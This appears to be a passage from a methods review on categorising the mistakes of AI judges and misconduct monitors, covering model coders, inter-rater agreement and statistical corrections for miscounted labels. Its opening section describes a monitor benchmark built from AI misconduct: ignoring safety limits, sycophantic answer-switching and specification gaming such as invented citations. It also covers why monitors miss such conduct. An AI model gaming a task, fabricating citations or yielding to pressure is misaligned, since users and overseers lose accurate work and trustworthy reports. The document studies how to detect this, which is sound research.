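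- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 samples): the model ignores an explicit limit, for example by helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 samples): a hint or social pressure in the prompt steers the model to a wrong answer.
- **Specification gaming** (876 samples): the model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task, for example by inventing citations.

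Each sample was built to belong to a particular type, so nobody had to classify it after a monitor failed. The sycophancy samples include only cases in which the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. For gaming, two experts reviewed each response, and it counted only if both agreed. Requiring agreement makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes the disputed cases that would show how hard the category is to apply. Real misconduct will often be less clear than the cases that remain.

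Knowing which type of error a monitor makes is useful for training it. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 153,581 examples of good and bad conduct, and it improved mostly on misconduct similar to its training examples. A developer whose monitor misses gaming would therefore probably need to train it on examples of gaming.

The type of misbehavior does not explain why a monitor missed it. Suppose three monitors fail to flag an agent that invented its citations. The first received the agent's text without the sources, the second had the sources but did not compare them with the text, and the third detected the invention but classified it as harmless. All three missed specification gaming, but the first needs the sources, the second needs an instruction to check citations, and the third needs a clearer rule about what counts as misconduct.

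Coders can identify such reasons only if the monitor leaves some evidence. Yang and colleagues tested monitors by asking them either for a verdict alone or for a verdict with quotes of any misconduct they found. Neither instruction produces an explanation for a miss, since the monitor reports only that it found nothing. A developer who wants to classify misses could ask for a short reason with every verdict, although this would cost more and the reason might be wrong.

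False alarms need a different scheme, because there is no misconduct to classify. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each good response with a bad one on the same task, so researchers can at least record which type of misconduct the false alarm arose under. One likely source of false alarms, according to Yang and colleagues, is a model that begins to follow a misleading hint and later corrects itself. A monitor that reacts to the early steps would flag an acceptable answer.

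Anthropic's account of Claude Code sorts a deployed monitor's misses by cause. It separates dangers the monitor did not detect from those it detected but wrongly classed as approved by the user. The evidence is thin, with only about nine misses, but the categories are easy to reuse. An annotator can ask whether the monitor identified the action, detected the danger and correctly assessed the user's permission, and can check each answer against the monitor's explanation.

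### The schemes side by side

The table lists the unit each scheme counts, the question it answers and whether a unit can have several labels. The last column gives a published agreement figure and what it measures, because several of these figures measure agreement on a decision other than the choice of category.

| Scheme | Unit | Facet | Exclusive? | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, seven judge errors | A run that at least four of five judge designs got wrong | Direction, then a mix of visible form, mechanism and condition | Yes | 0.957 for the categories, on 30 runs |
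| Shevtsova and colleagues, confused grades | One graded answer | True grade and given grade | Yes | None, one coder |
| Peng and colleagues, two failure modes | A verdict on one requirement | Visible form, close to direction | Not stated | 0.808 for the reference labels |
| Pan and colleagues, 13 kinds of requirement | One requirement | What the judge had to check | Apparently | 0.70 for the reference labels |
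| Zhang and colleagues, four causes of unfair tests | A task with a faulty test | Contributing condition | No | 0.80 for whether a task has a suspicious check |
| Norman and colleagues, position and verbosity bias | A set of verdicts | Effect of order or length | No | Not applicable, no coders |
| Yang and colleagues, three types of misconduct | One response | What the monitor should have flagged | Yes | None, experts kept only gaming cases on which they agreed |

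## Language models as coders

Classifying errors by hand is slow. The full dataset for MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures, has 1,642 runs, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, apply the categories to all of them. Many other studies also use models as coders. Fei and colleagues had experts label 50 research runs and a model label all 800. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) used a model to classify 30,000 answers. Some studies use no human coders. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude coded all 96 runs and rated its own confidence as low for only two, but such ratings don't show whether the labels are right.

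A model that codes the errors of a similar model may share the weakness that caused them. Suppose an AI judge approves a run because it overlooks the word "nearest" in the task, and a second copy of the same model has to classify the error. The second copy has a reference label showing that the verdict was wrong, but it may overlook the same word and attribute the error to something else. A third copy might then agree with it. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge this circularity in their own study, noting that two models may agree only because they share a weakness.

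### Agreement on the answer but not on the fault

Beesetty tested whether people would reproduce the labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 5, the inspector whose category counts depended on the order of the tests. Eleven native speakers, each of a different language, reviewed 179 solutions to maths problems. They saw the same translated problem, reference answer and solution as the model. They first decided whether the final answer was correct. If it was not, they decided whether the solver had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it, which is a plain description of Compositional Collapse. They did not see the category's name or the model's labels.

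The reviewers and the model agreed on whether the answer was correct for 97.8% of solutions, with a kappa of 0.932. All four disagreements came from cut-off text. In two of them, the reviewer's copy ended before the final answer.

For the 142 solutions that the reviewers considered wrong, agreement on Collapse was 50.7% and kappa was 0.093:

| | Native speaker: yes | Native speaker: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
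| **Model: yes** | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| **Model: no** | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| **Total** | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The model's label is a poor predictor of what a person would decide. Native speakers found Collapse in 40% of the solutions the model had marked yes and 29% of those it had marked no. PABAK and AC1 are often high when kappa is low, but here both were below 0.02, so the way kappa corrects for chance does not explain its low value.

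Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 solutions independently. The second reviewers marked 21 as "unclear". On the other 121, the first and second reviewers agreed 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.659, while neither group had a kappa above 0.094 with the model. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the model's low agreement with them had to come from something other than a vague category.

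### The same model with the human instructions

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word. On the 106 solutions that the model and both reviewers labelled yes or no, its kappa with the second reviewers was 0.636, up from 0.147 with the original prompt. The model found Collapse in 44.3% of these solutions, close to the reviewers' rates of about 41%. The kappa between its new and earlier labels was only 0.197, so the two prompts had in effect defined different categories with the same name.

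The original prompt differed from the human instructions in four ways. Its definition also covered details the solver had invented, it required evidence of every fault on the list, it had no example, and it had the model judge against the reference answer. The experiment removed all four differences at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

The figure of 0.636 also somewhat overstates the agreement. Kappa with the first reviewers was only 0.537. The model called 15 of the 121 solutions unclear, and excluding them probably removed some of the hardest cases. Even so, 0.537 is far above anything the original prompt achieved.

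### Defective items

The model used the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. Beesetty split the disagreements by language, read the problems behind the largest gaps, and found a translation error. In the English version of two similar problems, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the solver has to calculate what share of all the animals have spots. The reference answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changed the right answer to 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the twelve models tested gave the reference answer in either language.

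The inspector found Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions to these problems, while the two rounds of reviewers found it in 4 and 8. One reviewer, who had not been asked about the translation, noted that the solver had left out the puppies because the text did not mention spots. A gate like the one in Dong and colleagues' audit would have classified these cases as broken tasks before anyone looked for a fault in the reasoning.

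With these two problems excluded in every language, the model used the label just 1.17 times as often as the reviewers did, but kappa rose only to 0.180. The defect therefore explains much of the inflated count but little of the disagreement about individual solutions.

Beesetty also compared the numbers in each translation automatically. This check found a Chinese problem in which a missing quantity changed the answer from 40 to 500. It could not find the missing spots, because every number was still there.

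Other studies suggest that model coders often overlook defective items. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain what had gone wrong in 297 cases without giving them any categories. The strongest models gave the same explanation as a human expert in about two thirds of cases, but tended to oversimplify when the question was ambiguous or the evaluation was faulty. In one example, the reference answer and the system's answer were both correct under different readings of the question, but GPT-4o reported only that they didn't match. These models are now old, but this weakness is especially serious in a study of evaluators, because the coder first has to decide whether the evaluator was wrong.

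*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports a similar gap for newer models. Three people reviewed 127 questions that a model had apparently got wrong, and by majority vote they blamed 15.7% on a bad or ambiguous reference. The figure was 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is inexact because the 127 questions included extra ones that a model had already flagged, and the models' percentages do not seem to come from the same set.

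### Limits of the comparison

Beesetty's study covers one category and eight problem structures, all in school-level maths. Each language had only one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer would look the same as a model that overused the label in that language. Beesetty was the first-round reviewer for Telugu. The sample deliberately included many solutions that the model had flagged, so its rates do not apply to the full dataset.

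The instructions for both rounds contained the same example, and so did the prompt that brought the model into agreement with the reviewers. The reviewers and the model may all have adopted a narrow reading that the example suggested. A third round with a different example would test this.

An early version of the comparison was misleading because it covered only the six languages whose reviews had come back. In those languages, the model and the reviewers found Collapse at almost the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%). The solvers did best in those six languages, and the large gaps appeared only when reviews for the other languages arrived.

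### Finding the source of disagreement

Low agreement between a model and a person can come from the category, the prompt, the model or the item. Each possibility has its own test:

| Possible source | Test | Beesetty's result |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A second person labels the same cases | Kappa of 0.659, so people could apply the category |
| Prompt | The same model receives the human instructions | Kappa with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 |
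| Model | Other models receive the original prompt | No improvement, with kappas between −0.13 and 0.09 |
| Item | Someone reads the cases behind one-sided disagreements | Two translations lacked a necessary phrase |

A second human coder is the most informative addition, because without one a researcher can't tell whether disagreement comes from a poor coder or a poor category. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol label 2,857 failed attempts by AI agents with any of 17 kinds of error. Two people also labelled 42 attempts. Their kappa with each other was 0.472, and the model's average kappa with them was 0.538. The model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing it with a better one would probably not help much. The definitions already specify the required evidence and the exclusions, so a detailed codebook does not guarantee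 agreement.

The average combines two different agreement rates. The model agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 86.8%. The model's labels mostly follow the first annotator's reading of the categories, so the published rates might differ if the second annotator's reading were the standard.

A low score can be hard to interpret without a second human coder. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 agent runs, about half of them unsafe. GPT-5.4 flagged 87.1% of the unsafe runs but chose the right one of 14 failure modes for only 13.5%. Part of this gap may come from the labels. When people audited the dataset before release, they corrected only 5 of the safe or unsafe verdicts but changed the finer labels on 129 of the unsafe runs, about a quarter. Each run also has only one failure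 mode marked as correct, even where several are plausible.

### Large differences between categories

Oladri and colleagues studied quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. They wanted to know whether it changes how models reason as well as how often they are right. Two people sorted 300 answers into six categories with a kappa of 0.906. Llama-3.3-70B then labelled the 30,000 answers, and a second model judged a sample of 600. The two models agreed on 71.3% of the sample, but the figure varied greatly between categories:

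| Category | Meaning | Human kappa | Agreement between models | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Correct and fully reasoned | 0.852 | 90.3% | 227 |
| Hollow Convergence | Correct, but with incomplete reasoning | 0.723 | 82.2% | 73 |
| Shortcut Collapse | Wrong after skipping a necessary step | 1.000 | 80.6% | 155 |
| Premise Hijacking | Wrong after accepting a false assumption | 1.000 | 38.8% | 85 |
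| Overcounting | Wrong after continuing past the right answer | 1.000 | 7.7% | 13 |
| Confidence Snowballing | Wrong because one early error carried through | 1.000 | 0.0% | 36 |

People agreed perfectly on the three categories that the models could not reproduce, so the categories are probably not the main problem. The prompt or the models are more likely causes. But the human figures for rare categories may depend on very few cases, since Overcounting made up only about 2% of the models' sample.

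This affects one of the study's main findings. In the smallest model, quantisation appeared to reduce Confidence Snowballing from 15.8% of wrong answers to almost none, while Shortcut Collapse rose from 44% to 78%. Oladri and colleagues treat Snowballing as a less certain category, but the finding needs more caution than that, because the second coder confirmed no cases. The same shift would appear if Llama merely classified the quantised model's answers differently. Comparing Llama's labels with the human labels on the 300 answers would test this more directly than adding another model.

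Cemri and colleagues compared their model coder with human experts. When o1 received only the definitions of MAST's 14 failure modes, its kappa with the experts was 0.58. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt raised it to 0.77. With those examples, o1 still missed 23% of the failure modes that the experts had found, and about 17% of the failure modes it reported were ones the experts had not found. Its accuracy was higher, at 94%, because accuracy also counts agreement that a mode is absent, and most modes are absent from most runs.

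The 0.77 figure combines all 14 modes and comes from at most 21 runs, the total that the experts labelled for their agreement studies. It doesn't show how well o1 recognises a rare mode such as withholding information, for which a few wrong labels could outnumber the right ones.

### Errors that models share

Adding more model coders helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the reference. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine models:

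$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

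*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. It also shows that the choice of models makes some difference, since two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

Judges with different designs may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with JEV and a similar system, Decider, which both return probabilities without written reasoning. On the cases where JEV was most confidently wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

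Some of these repeated errors may not be errors. Among items rated by several people, most of JEV's confident mistakes were on items the raters disagreed about. The judges also read shortened or reworded criteria instead of the raters' full instructions, which could have shifted all the judges' answers in the same direction. This would be another case of the prompt problem that Beesetty found.

These studies concern verdicts, and models may behave differently when they code error categories. The only direct evidence here comes from Beesetty, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kappa was 0.333 with the inspector but below 0.1 with each reviewer. Two models from different companies agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, though they had the same prompt.

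Missing evidence can mislead a whole panel of models. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three models checked labels that a program had given to 150 failed runs. The definitions of two categories depended on technical flags that the models could not see. None of the models chose either category, although the program had assigned 45 of the runs to those two categories. At least two models agreed on 88% of the runs, and a reader would not have been able to detect the problem from that figure.

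### The same model twice

A simpler test is to give the same model the same cases again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran each of three models three times. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, even Qwen 3 had an alpha of only 0.56 and gave the same answer all three times in 61.3% of cases.

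Norman and colleagues found much higher consistency in some judges, so consistency probably depends on the task as well as the model. A researcher can measure it for a particular codebook with little effort.

Turning off random sampling makes a model nearly always repeat its answer, but this hides the uncertainty and does not improve the labels. For all three models, the majority answer of three runs matched human labels slightly more often than the answer without sampling (80.6% accuracy against 79.2% for Qwen 3). Taking the majority answer can't correct a misunderstanding that occurs in every run, such as one caused by the definition.

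### Instructions, evidence and abstention

Giving people and models identical instructions is the best-supported remedy. It takes almost no effort, and it removed most of the disagreement in Beesetty's experiment. The shortened solutions and the missing flags show that the inputs also need to match. Labelled examples are probably an important part of the instructions, since adding them improved MAST's result from 0.58 to 0.77.

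A model told that a run failed may be biased toward finding a fault, so the outcome is better left out of the prompt. Pitre and colleagues therefore concealed it when they compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. A study of AI judges could give the coder a mix of correct and wrong verdicts and measure how often it finds faults in the correct ones.

Requiring quoted evidence has a limited effect on a model's labels. Beesetty's original prompt required an exact quotation for every fault, but the model still found Collapse far more often than people did. A quotation can be accurate without showing that the category applies. Zhou and colleagues rejected labels without references to the record, but including the 49 rejected sets would have changed each category's rate by less than 0.54 percentage points. Quotations still help people check labels quickly.

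Once Claude could answer "unclear", it did so for 26 of Beesetty's 142 solutions. Leaving out such cases can make agreement look better. Kappa between Beesetty's two reviewers was 0.659 without the unclear cases, 0.650 when they counted as "no" and 0.467 when they counted as "yes". It makes sense to report the number of abstentions and the range of results.

### A second critical pass

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had a model check its own labels. They used GPT-4o to find six themes in about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software, discussed whether projects were ready to graduate from a trial period. The model had done well on a test set, but when one of the researchers reviewed 60 positive labels for each theme, between 8% and about half were wrong, depending on the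 theme.

In most of its mistakes, the model either ignored part of a definition, for example by counting an email as "mentor engagement" merely because a mentor wrote it, or mistook a debate about a criterion for a judgement that a project met it. Rodrigues's judge similarly mistook mentioning an error for asserting it.

The researchers described both mistakes in a second prompt. GPT-4o then reviewed each positive label for the four worst themes, along with the reason it had first given, and withdrew the label if no valid reason remained. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market value. The other two themes improved by 0.04 and 0.05. The second pass used the same model as the first, so the improvement probably came from the researchers' description of the mistakes. A general request to check the work might have helped much less.

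This method corrects only false positives. In Beesetty's table, it could remove some of the 56 cases that only the model labeled Collapse, but it would never examine the 14 that only the reviewers labeled Collapse. It saves the most work when a category is rare. The first pass gave positive labels in 15% of cases, so a second pass on those took far less work than repeating the whole task.

### Human checks for each category

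Coders from different model families are useful for finding cases that need human review. Their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right, because their errors overlap. People therefore still need to check some of the labels, including some that all the models agree on.

Agreement can range from 0% to 90.3% between categories, so a single overall check is not enough. For each category, people need to check a sample of the model's positive labels and a sample of its negative ones. With 60 positive labels, the number Dunivin and colleagues used, they could estimate a false positive rate of 50% to within about 13 percentage points. Missed cases are harder to measure. If the model missed a category in 1% of the cases it labelled negative, a random sample of 60 negatives would have a 55% chance of containing no misses. Researchers can use the error rates from these checks to correct the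 model's totals.

People who check a model's labels should not see them before choosing their own. In Li and colleagues' study of GitHub failures, a person and a model agreed on the type of failure with a kappa of 0.81. The study used the model's suggestions as candidate labels, so this agreement may partly reflect the model's influence on the person. Li and colleagues treat the figure only as supporting evidence.

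## Turning labels into counts that can be compared

Once coders have labelled a judge's errors, researchers usually count the labels and compare the totals with another judge's. The comparison can mislead even if every label is right, because the result depends on what the researchers divide the count by. Coding mistakes distort the comparison further, and this distortion can be larger than the difference the researchers want to measure. Several methods correct for this distortion, using different assumptions.

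### Shares, rates and opportunities

Suppose judges A and B each give 1,000 verdicts, and coders count how many of their errors are of type X.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors of type X | 40 | 30 |
| Type X as a share of errors | 40% | 60% |
| Type X per verdict | 4% | 3% |

Judge A makes 40 errors of type X and 60 other errors, while judge B makes 30 of type X and 20 others. B makes fewer type X errors, but they make up 60% of its errors, compared with 40% of A's, because its other errors fall by more. An engineer who saw only the shares might conclude that B is worse at whatever X involves. Shares are useful for deciding what to fix first in one judge, but comparing two judges requires rates.

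A rate per verdict can mislead too if the judges graded different runs. Human reliability analysts, who estimate how often the operators of a plant will make a given mistake, divide by the number of occasions on which someone could have made it:

$$\text{error probability} = \frac{\text{errors of one type}}{\text{opportunities for that type}}$$

If type X is a kind of miss, a judge can make it only on a faulty run. Suppose A made 40 of these errors on 400 faulty runs and B made 30 on 200. A's error rate is then 10% and B's is 15%, so B is worse at avoiding this error. The simplest precaution is to give both judges the same runs, so that they have the same number of chances to make it.

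When an error is possible in only some runs, counting the opportunities for it takes more work. For example, a judge can overlook an earlier screenshot only if the evidence appears before the final screen. The count has to include every run that meets this condition, even those the judge graded correctly. Labelling a random sample of all runs is usually enough to estimate it.

### How coding mistakes change a total

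Let $p$ be the true share of errors that belong to a category. A coder with sensitivity $Se$ finds $p \times Se$ of them. With specificity $Sp$, the coder also wrongly adds a fraction $1 - Sp$ of the errors that do not belong. The observed share is therefore

$$q = p \times Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, this gives:

| True share | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Observed share |
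|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 32.0% | 3.0% | 35.0% |

If the category makes up 5% of one judge's errors and 10% of another's, the observed shares are 8.75% and 12.5%, so a twofold difference appears as a ratio of 1.43. Coding more errors makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

The coder overcounts rare categories and undercounts common ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the two kinds of mistake cancel out:

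$$p = \frac{1-Sp}{(1-Se)+(1-Sp)}$$

In this example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the category makes up 20% of errors. If 200 of 1,000 errors belong to the category, the coder misses 40 of them and wrongly adds 40 others. The total is still 200, which is correct, but a fifth of the cases labelled with the category don't belong there, and anyone looking for a common cause will read those 40 irrelevant cases along with the rest.

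This kind of luck occurs in real data. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges choose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. For one pair of chatbots, the interval around the raw win rate from the judge GPT-5.2 nearly always contained the voters' rate, even though GPT-5.2 appears to have disagreed with voters on about a quarter of the comparisons. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the interval never contained the voters' rate. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that a coder's labels are sound, and there is no reason to expect the match to last when the true share changes.

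### Working back to the true share

Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the distortion. Expanding the formula for the observed share and collecting the terms that contain $p$ gives

$$q = p\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, an observed 8.75% becomes (0.0875 − 0.05)/0.75 = 5%, and 12.5% becomes 10%.

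The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one who applies the label equally often to members and non-members. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when $J$ is 0, because the labels then contain no information about the true share. A small $J$ is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures. For example, if the first reviewers' labels for Compositional Collapse are taken as correct, Beesetty's model inspector had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.38, so $J$ was 0.11. A one-point error in the observed share would move the corrected share by about nine points.

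Researchers rarely know the sensitivity and specificity exactly. They estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of errors that people have also labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use the approximation

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of errors with only a model's label, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of members and non-members in the calibration set. For a rare category, the middle term usually dominates. Researchers who want to correct the count of a rare category therefore need a good estimate of how often the coder applies the label wrongly, which requires many non-members. The formula can also return an impossible value. If the coder above applied the label to only 4% of errors, the corrected share would be −1.3%, and Lee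 and colleagues would report 0.

The correction extends to taxonomies in which each error gets one of several labels. Suppose a coder sorts misses into "requirement not mentioned", "wrongly reported as met" and "excused". The columns of the matrix below are the true categories, and each column shows how the coder labels errors of that kind:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.37\\0.45\\0.18\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2&0\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0&0&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.30\\0.50\\0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

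The observed shares equal the coders' confusion matrix times the true shares, so multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers the true ones. If coders can hardly tell two categories apart, the columns for those categories are nearly identical and the inverse becomes unstable. Merging the two categories is then safer than correcting their shares.

With $k$ categories, the matrix also has $k(k-1)$ independent entries to estimate, or 42 for a seven-category taxonomy like that of Wang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a calibration set of 200. Correction brought four of the six counts much closer to the truth. The count for "weak accept", for instance, went from 312 to 265, and the true count was 250. The other two counts hardly improved, and the standard errors of the two largest categories more than tripled.

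### Judges whose errors are harder to code

Applying the same correction to every judge can create false differences between them, because a coder may be more accurate on one judge's errors than on another's. Suppose a category makes up 10% of the errors of both judge A and judge B, but B writes longer explanations that are easier to misread. The coder's sensitivity is 0.8 on both judges' errors, but its specificity is 0.95 on A's and 0.90 on B's. The observed shares are then 12.5% for A and 17% for B. Correcting both with A's figures gives 10% for A and 16% for B, a difference due entirely to the coder's lower specificity on B's errors.

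*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case among AI judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction increased that false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model separately avoided the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

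Checking whether $J$ differs between judges is worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in $J$ could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, and weakening the conclusion when either looks bad.

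Lee and colleagues argue that a calibration set can be reused because the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the true share differs between the calibration set and the new data. This is an advantage if the coder's error rates stay the same, but Fiedler's results show that those rates can change even when the coder and the prompt don't. Having people label a random sample of each judge's errors costs more but removes the need to assume that the rates are stable.

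### Many model labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use sensitivity or specificity at all. A model labels every error, and people label a random sample. In the sample, researchers calculate how far the model's share is above or below the human share, and then subtract that difference from the model's share in the rest:

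$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{M}_{\text{rest}} - \left(\bar{M}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{H}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

$\bar M$ is the share of errors that the model puts in the category, and $\bar H$ is the share that people put there. If the model puts 10% of the sample and 9% of the rest in the category, and people put 6% of the sample there, the estimate is 9% − (10% − 6%) = 5%.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the human share and adjusts it by a weighted difference between the model's two shares:

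$$\hat p_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{H}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{M}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{M}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Researchers choose the weight $\lambda$ to minimise the variance of the estimate. When the model's labels are poor, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The methods can be compared on the earlier example using the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper. In that example, 5% of 1,000 errors truly belong to a category. A model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 labels all 1,000 errors, and people label a random 200.

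| Method | Expected estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's raw count | 8.75% | ±1.8 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 5% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5% | ±5.0 points |
| PPI | 5% | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | 5% | ±2.6 points |

The raw count has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI are both less precise than using only the human labels. PPI++ is the only method that improves on the human labels here, and it does so modestly.

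Comparisons on real data support this ranking. On the chatbot votes, with human labels for 10% of the cases, Chen and colleagues' 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals cover most of the range from 0 to 1, so they are too wide to be useful. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

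Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain from PPI++ as the number of human labels that would give the same precision:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ is the total number of cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.33, so the 200 human labels are worth about 273. If the category made up 40% of errors, $\rho^2$ would be 0.59 with the same coder, and the labels would be worth about 380. A model coder therefore helps least with rare categories, where researchers most want to save effort. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and abandoning the model's labels below 0.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas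 for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs.

The correction is needed even when the model and people agree closely. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equal groups, where a sound test should report a difference 5% of the time. With yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw labels could report one about 37% of the time. With numerical scores, the risk of reporting a false difference was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small systematic bias is more likely to look statistically significant when labels have little random noise. The corrected tests reported a difference close to 5% of the time.

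PPI depends on people labelling a random sample of the same errors. Suppose researchers enriched the sample so that half of it belonged to a category whose true share is 5%. The model would assign 42.5% of the sample to the category, which is 7.5 points too low, so PPI would add 7.5 points to the 8.75% observed elsewhere and estimate 16.25%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 5%, since enrichment alone does not change the model's sensitivity or specificity. The sample must also exclude any cases used to improve the model's prompt. Otherwise the model will look more accurate in the sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

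Design-based supervised learning (DSL) uses a sample in which some errors had a better chance of selection than others, provided that the researchers know each chance and none is zero. Another model first predicts the human label from the coder's label and facts about the case, such as the length of the run. Every error then receives the value

$$\tilde y = g + \frac{r}{\pi}\,(y - g)$$

where $g$ is the prediction, $y$ is the human label, $\pi$ is the chance of selection, and $r$ is 1 if people labelled the case and 0 otherwise. If the prediction is 0.3, an unsampled error keeps the value 0.3. An error that had a 10% chance of selection and that people placed in the category gets 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3. Such values make no sense for a single error, but their average is right even if the predictions are poor. Researchers can also use them in a regression, for example to find out whether longer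 runs make an error more likely.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL) and reports low bias on 18 text classification tasks. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference (PPI) on four datasets. DSL was more accurate on average, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than using the human labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. PPI is the more predictable choice for a simple count.

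Recommendations differ on how many human labels are needed. Arawjo advises at least 30 for each group and doesn't report corrected results for groups with fewer than 15. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found both methods unstable below 200 labels, but they were estimating five regression coefficients at once, which needs more data than estimating a single share. Neither minimum suits a rare category. If a category makes up 5% of errors, a random sample of 30 errors has a 21% chance of containing none from that category.

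### Samples that favour difficult cases

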